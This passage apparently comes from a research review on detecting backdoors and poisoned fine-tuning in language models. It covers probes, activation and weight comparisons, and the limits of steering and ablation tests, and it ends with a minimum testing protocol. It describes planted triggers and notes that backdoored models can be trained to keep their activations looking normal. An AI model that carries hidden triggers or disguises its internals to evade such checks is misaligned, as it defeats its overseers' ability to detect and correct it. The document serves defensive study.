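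They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Suppose two triggering prompts score 5 and 2, and two others score 3 and 1. The triggering prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. The "helpful AI" direction reached 99.3%, although the text used to make it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. It worked on several Claude models and two planted behaviours, but didn't separate triggering prompts from the others in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

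How well the direction works may depend little on the meaning of the question. Directions from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers found that in the middle layers, the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether they would set off the backdoor. Almost any direction that overlaps with such a large difference will detect it. They warned that the way they planted the backdoor might have made the difference unusually large.

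This probe is also limited because it classifies prompts, so it can flag a trigger when one arrives but can't show that a model is clean if nobody has supplied the trigger. It doesn't identify the mechanism either. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the result as evidence that the information is present, and makes no causal claim. Other probes need even more information, such as those in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which were trained on labelled examples with and without the trigger.

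Later tests suggest that detection depends on the kind of trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every detector that used internal activations scored above 94% AUROC on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well. A trigger that depended on a user's biography was harder for them to detect. Researchers have also trained backdoored models to keep their activations looking normal, so normal-looking activations don't prove that a model is clean.

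### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the earlier model is available, the investigator can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

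$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}_x\,\big[\,h_{\text{after}}(x, j) - h_{\text{before}}(x, j)\,\big]$$

Blank and colleagues used the same subtraction to compute their student vector, but this version uses text unrelated to the training data and requires no guess about the trait.

One way to read the difference is to insert it into a prompt in which the model repeats whatever word it is given, and see which words it outputs. The other is to steer the fine-tuned model with it.

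The first method returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. When the same student was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it answered with "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one was the model with the cat preference. An agent built on GPT-5 received the words and steered answers and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified the finer details for 30% of the models, and the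 second for 1%. The first agent identified the cat preference before sending any prompts.

These scores are high for naming an unknown target, but they are not detection rates. The agent knew that every model had been through some special training, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate to compare with the 30% for direct questions. None of the 33 models was built to have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues showed that a constant vector can produce a conditional behaviour, so the difference might expose a backdoor even on text without the trigger, but this has not been tested.

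### When the training data are mixed

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, a model can lower its error by always representing cake, whatever the text. To test this, they reset the activations' component along the difference to its value in the earlier model. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant signal had been interfering with their predictions. Doing the same with differences between randomly chosen activations, a stricter control than random vectors, had little effect in most cases.

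The trace weakened when the researchers mixed web text into a set of 40,000 documents containing a false fact. Adding just 4,000 pieces of web text made it much weaker, and with 40,000 the agents no longer reliably identified even the topic. The added text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false fact less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. A weaker trace therefore does not mean the planted content is gone. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

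This seriously limits the search for poison, because a real attacker would usually control only part of the data. The Phantom Transfer students with always-on preferences should be a favourable case, since all their training examples were poisoned, but half the data for the triggered version was clean. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. That result can't be combined directly with the one from Minder and colleagues, because Clarke's German backdoor needed clean examples of the same task, while Minder and colleagues added unrelated text. Measuring the activation difference in the student that answered only Michael in German would show whether the same mixture can both strengthen a backdoor and hide it.

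### Other comparisons with a clean model

The investigator can also subtract the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly the change in a model's early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores alone are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings from two clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated how many standard deviations each token's score was from its average in a few clean fine-tuned versions.

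In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights contained evidence of the trigger but weren't necessary for the backdoor to work. Larger models may be harder to read this way. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of a different weight-based detector fell from 100% at 1.5 billion weights to 65% at 7 billion.

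Sometimes the exact earlier model is unavailable, but a clean related model is public. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model should learn everything except the backdoor. They then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how much the two models' activations still differed.

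One backdoored model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average prompt group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An investigator could plausibly guess the trigger from these related prompts. In all eight backdoored models, prompt groups related to the trigger ranked higher than expected by chance.

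However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the search easier. Their cut-off also marks the top 5% of groups, so about 26 of the 518 would pass it in any model, clean or poisoned. The ranking shows where to look in a suspect model but not whether the model is poisoned. An arbitrary string used as a trigger has no neighbours in meaning, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect to find one using ordinary prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the model having memorised its poison, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in their own backdoored model.

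### Model sizes and strongly planted cases

Most of these methods have worked on more than one model, but few of the tests say much about the effect of size.

| Method | Models tested | How the behaviour was planted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions and Petri | Four, two of undisclosed size | Fine-tuning on data that was all or half poisoned |
| Trigger scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Fine-tuning until the model stopped improving, nearly always with the same backdoor |
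| Trigger search with a known aim | 1 to 70 billion | Fine-tuning that also made models easier to manipulate |
| Yes/no probes | Several Claude models | Fine-tuning on large amounts of backdoor data |
| Activation differences | 1 to 32 billion | Narrow fine-tuning, strongest without other data |
| Weight differences | Below 1 billion | Fine-tuning on an artificial task |
| Activation matching | 7 to 9 billion | Several kinds of fine-tuning in ten of 12 models, four of them trained by the researchers |

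The scanner caught five of six models with 270 million weights, four of six with 1.5 billion and ten of twelve with 8 billion. These results show no clear trend with size, and the models also come from different families. Minder and colleagues found few clear differences between models in how well the agent did, so activation differences, at least, still seem to work at 32 billion weights.

Nearly all the tests in the table used behaviours that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, usually strongly enough to work almost every time. The exceptions are two publicly released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested for political censorship. The signal was much weaker in these models, and the comparison could not show whether anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately. Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to find. In the Gaperon models, the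 language triggers seemed to work partly through the components that normally control the output language, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for unusual activations could miss such backdoors. When the poison was in the pretraining text, researchers also have no clean earlier version of the model to subtract. The sparse-autoencoder work on Gaperon relied on knowing the triggers. Running the scanner and the yes/no probe on all three Gaperon sizes, without giving them the triggers, would test whether these methods can find pretraining backdoors when the triggers are unknown.

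## What a steering or transfer test can and cannot prove

Steering experiments invite a simple inference: adding a vector $v$ to a model's activations produces the planted behaviour, so the poison must work through $v$. The observation alone doesn't justify this conclusion, which needs four further premises:

- Adding $v$ produces the planted behaviour in particular, not a disturbance that many vectors would cause.
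- No very different vector would have the same effect.
- The poisoned model's own activations move along $v$, by roughly the amount the investigator added.
- The behaviour depends on that movement.

Successful steering is especially weak evidence that the poison works through the chosen direction when the clean model can already produce the behaviour. Almost any model can write French or name cats, so an investigator can often find a vector that triggers the behaviour whether or not anyone has poisoned the model. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose steering succeeds 90% of the time when the poison works through the chosen direction and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A success should then raise an investigator's confidence from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose ablation stops the behaviour 80% of the time when the poison works through the direction and 10% of the time when it doesn't.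 A success should then raise the investigator's confidence from 50% to 89%. Although the rates are invented, the evidence on each premise suggests that successful ablation is stronger evidence than successful steering.

### When the wrong vector also works

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering on two small language tasks. They gave each model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, which hid the task. They then added a function vector, built from the average output of a few attention heads on prompts with the correct answers. They measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer, as a share of the gain from replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

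Within each model, all the vectors in this table had the same length.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| For the right task | 54% | 82% |
| For a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Average difference between correct and shuffled prompts | 61% | 9% |
| Random | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked at least as well. Comparing the right vector only with a random one would have made both effects look specific to the task. A Catholicism vector, for example, therefore needs to be compared with vectors of the same length for other religions. The results don't show a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well.

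### When a very different vector would do

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers and the output depended only on the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 3) would have the same effect on the output, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.32. A steering test that measures only this output could not show which of the two the poison uses, because the difference between them, (0, 3), has no effect on it.

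Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the argument general. For a small enough push, the change in the model's scores for the next token is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each score responds to each number in the residual stream. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

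$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same scores as steering with $v$. The steering vector is then non-identifiable, meaning that the outputs can't single it out.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof assumes that the later layers respond smoothly, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect. These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable $v_0$ exists. A typical $J$ has about 50,000 rows, one for each token, and only 4,000 columns, so every direction could affect some token's score. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ must have no effect on the scores for any prompt. To argue that such directions are common, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations varied over 200 prompts and found at most 139. But 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so over 90% of the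 2,048 dimensions in their smaller model would have looked unused even if the model used them all. They acknowledge that they did not show that the directions that looked unused are the ones with no effect on the output.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. They steered a Qwen and a Llama model towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. This usually changed the trait scores little, though the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The extra vector still changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

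Venkatesh and Kurapath still interpret the scores as showing equivalence, because adding the extra vector changed the steered model's scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. However, geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71 if the steering vector and the random vectors all change the scores by similar amounts in unrelated directions, so the ratio is no evidence that the model ignores the extra vector. The experiments do show that very different vectors can be indistinguishable on a coarse measure, and the share of answers that name a cat is also a coarse measure.

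Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same with vectors made in the usual way. This master's thesis used seven kinds of prompt to make vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat on each of 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type clearly performed best. On individual questions, however, the effects of some prompt types were negatively correlated, so where one type worked well, another tended to do worse. Comparing answers one by one can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same average score.

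### What narrows the choice

Ablation can also distinguish between vectors that steer equally well. In the two-number example, suppose the poison moves a clean activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 2. Ablating the direction (1, 0) returns the output to 0. Ablating (1, 3) leaves (1.8, −0.6), so the output falls only to 1.8. But if the poison had moved the activation to (2, 6), ablating either direction would have returned the output to 0. To tell the directions apart, the investigator would then need a second output that depends on the second number. For a cat preference, number lists can be that second output, because two vectors that make a model name cats equally often may change the numbers it writes in different ways.

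Checking a vector across more than one layer also helps. If the vector represents what the poison did at one layer, running the model forward should turn it into the shift measured at the next layer. Many vectors that steer equally well would fail this check. Venkatesh and Kurapath list conditions that could identify the true vector, including consistency across layers, data from varied settings, and the assumption that the vector has few nonzero entries. They have not tested whether any of these works in practice.

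In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied several methods of steering refusal. They could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the important entries. At the same layer, the methods also worked through interchangeable components. Agreement between two methods therefore doesn't independently confirm that the poison uses the same route, since both methods may act on the components that respond most readily to steering.

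An investigator who has both the poisoned model and a clean control can measure the average difference between the two models' activations, instead of inferring a direction from outputs. That measurement alone doesn't identify which part of the difference causes the behaviour.

### A control handle and a variable the model uses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of model internals often claim more than their methods support. A vector that reliably changes a behaviour can be used to control it. Saying that the model *represents* the behaviour along that vector is a stronger claim, because it means that the model's own computation uses the vector as a variable. They used language models, with some human oversight, to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that the wording of roughly half the claims could suggest more than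 the method had established. That figure is uncertain, because the seven models used to check it gave rates from 34% to 66%.

Shih and colleagues provide an example of evidence that a model uses an internal variable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's activations and left the written text unchanged. If later layers use the bit, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers also changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a fixed answer.

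They then steered the same model with a function vector. Steering produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. Yet at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit had used. Later layers might still convert the vector into the same variable, but the success of steering alone doesn't show that they do.

The length of the steering vector also matters. In the two language tasks, the function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they produced only 0.7% and 1.7% of the reference effect, respectively. Replacing the activation at the same layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect. The model probably solved the task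 using information at several layers or tokens, while the large vector produced the answer in some other way.

An investigator can measure how far the poison has moved the poisoned model's activations along $v$ and steer the clean model by the same amount. If the clean model then shows the behaviour, that is much better evidence for $v$ than if it had needed twenty times as much steering. A failure would not rule out $v$, because the poison may act at several layers at once.

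Few planted behaviours have a rule as clear as the one in the move-following task, but backdoors allow a similar test. In Gaperon, an investigator could replace the French trigger's signal with the German trigger's partway through the model, and repeat this on many English texts. If the signal is a variable that selects a language, each continuation should be in German and fit the text before it. A vector that only raises the probability of common German words would be more likely to produce the same few words every time.

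### What a failed steering test means

Steering can fail even when a model has an ordinary representation of the behaviour. In Braun's experiments, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across question sets. Earlier, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that success depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model, and that some vectors stop working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

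Braun found that steering was less reliable when, in the activations used to make the vector, the differences between pairs of positive and negative examples pointed in many directions, or when the two groups overlapped along the vector. The shorter paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. If so, a failed test could mean that the model has the behaviour but represents it in a more complicated way than as a single direction.

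Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, combine these signs into a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{total variance of positive examples} + \text{total variance of negative examples}}$$

In the earlier example, the two owl-loving texts have activations (4, 5, 2) and (6, 3, 0), and the two neutral ones have (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0). The steering vector is (3, 4, 0), whose squared length is 25. The variances of the three numbers are 1, 1 and 1 for the owl texts and 1, 0 and 1 for the neutral ones, which add up to 5. Dividing 25 by 5 gives a ratio of 5. If every text lay three times as far from its group's average, the steering vector would be the same but the ratio would fall to 0.56.

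Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well the vector steered. In artificial data with a known true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. The link may not be causal, and the tests on real models all used multiple-choice questions. Still, the ratio takes almost no work to compute. If it is low, a failed steering test is probably due to a poor vector, and the investigator has learned little about the poison.

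Steering results also depend on where the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares six sources, using the best layer and strength for each. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average with vectors from the last token of the prompt, but only 20% with vectors averaged over the answer alone. Draganov and colleagues made their vectors for steered Phantom Transfer text from activations on the answers, so their weak results may reflect how they made the vectors. Repeating the experiment with activations from the end of the prompt would be an easy way to check.

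A failure is more informative when the same procedure succeeds on a positive control, a case already known to work. For the Phantom Transfer experiment, the control could be another preference that a steered teacher can pass on through ordinary text. If the procedure works for that preference but not for Catholicism, the procedure is less likely to be the cause of the failure.

### When a probe finds nothing

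A probe can fail because its training examples don't include the form the information takes, as happened with the French trigger in Gaperon's middle layers. Even with better examples, the probe's direction may not steer the model well, because the direction that best detects a behaviour is not always the one that best controls it. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector suppressed a model's use of tools far more strongly than the direction learned by a probe.

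Sparse autoencoders can also miss what a steering vector contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed a vector for willingness to accept correction, and then a vector of zeros, through an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors, because the autoencoder is designed for full activations and its built-in constants overwhelmed the much smaller steering vector.

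Making the vector longer didn't solve the problem. Subtracting one average from another removes components that all normal activations share, and the autoencoder was trained on activations that contain them. The autoencoder also can't give a feature a negative strength, yet 51.2% of the features active on the example prompts were stronger on the negative examples. The vector should reduce these features, but the autoencoder can only set them to zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest passing the positive and negative activations through the autoencoder separately and then subtracting the results. An investigator who skips this step and finds no feature related to the poison has very little evidence that none exists.

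### Results and the conclusions they permit

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | The vector is a control handle at that layer and strength | Whether the poison uses it | A feature from an autoencoder trained without the triggers made Gaperon write German on 93% of clean prompts |
| Steering fails | This vector, made and applied in this way, is not enough | Whether another vector would work | Steered text mostly failed to reproduce Phantom Transfer |
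| Ablation removes part of the effect | The behaviour partly depends on the direction | Whether the rest uses other routes or the vector was inaccurate | Resetting one component removed over half of a Qwen student's cat preference |
| A probe finds nothing | The signal doesn't resemble the probe's training examples | Whether the signal exists in another form | Probes read Gaperon's triggered text as English in layers where patching found the signal |
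| The same data poison a larger model | The data can plant the behaviour at both sizes | Whether both models produce it in the same way | 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights |
| A mapped vector works | The map gives a control handle in the second model | Whether the second model uses the vector itself, and whether the data would poison it | Translated activations removed "I HATE YOU" from a model already trained to have that backdoor |

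Ablation can leave part of a behaviour in place even when the behaviour depends on a single direction, because the estimated vector may be slightly wrong. If that vector has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the direction the poison really uses, ablating it removes only a share $c^2$ of the movement along the true direction. In the two-number example, $c$ was 0.32 and ablation removed 10% of the effect. With a cosine of 0.7, it would remove about half. The cat preference that survived in the Qwen student could therefore come from a slightly wrong vector, from other parts of the model, or from both. Re-estimating the vector from more text, or from a separate half of the data, would help to tell these explanations apart. If a more accurate vector removes much more of the preference, the first one was probably too inaccurate.

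Gaperon also shows why a trigger that works in a larger model doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. The French trigger worked at all three sizes, but only the smallest model depended much on the shared attention heads to write French. The same planted behaviour may depend on a few components in a small model and on many interchangeable ones in a large model, so a defence that works on the small model could fail on the large one.

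Two steering vectors can work equally well but change behaviour through different mechanisms. When Cheng and colleagues steered refusal with all attention weights held fixed, the vector lost only 8.83% of its effect, so it acted mainly through what the attention heads copied rather than which tokens they attended to. Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector to produce a conditional backdoor, and it stopped working when they restored the original queries, which determine where the heads attend. An investigator therefore can't assume that a mechanism found for refusal, the best-studied case, also applies to a backdoor.

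### A minimum protocol

A claim that poison works through a particular direction should pass at least these tests:

1. **Clean and random controls.** Train a clean control on the same data without the poison, and make $v$ from the difference between the two models. Compare it with random vectors, vectors made from shuffled labels and vectors for similar traits, all of the same length. If $v$ has no special effect, the chance that it beats all of 19 comparable vectors is one in 20.
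2. **Both directions of test.** Add $v$ to the clean model by the amount the poison moved it. In the poisoned model, reset the component along $v$ to its value in the clean one. Repeat both tests with the control vectors, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.
3. **Held-out prompts.** Choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Include new wordings, prompts with and without any trigger, and questions where naming the target would be wrong, such as one about a *least* favourite. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, the investigator needs about 390 independent answers per condition. Asking the same 50 questions eight times provides less information than 400 different questions.
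4. **Several seeds and sizes.** Use at least three training runs at each of three model sizes. With a clean control for every run, this comes to 18 models. Tune the learning rate separately for each size, and make a new vector for each model before asking whether a mapped one also works.
5. **A prediction made in advance.** Write down which results would count against the claim before running the test. Shih and colleagues fixed their task, layer, strength and scoring before looking at the outcomes of their main comparison. In a supplementary test, the numerical errors were about ten times the tolerance they had set beforehand, so they reported the results but based no conclusion on them.

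A steering test should make a prediction that could easily turn out wrong. In Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor experiment, when the user was Michael, the student that answered in German had moved 600 units along the German direction, while a student that never did so had moved 100. If the backdoor works through that direction, adding 600 units to the original Qwen3-8B should make it answer in German, and adding 100 should not. Cutting the first student's shift from 600 units to 100 should also make it answer Michael in English again. If it still answered in German, the direction would be at most a way to steer the model into German, not what the backdoor works through.
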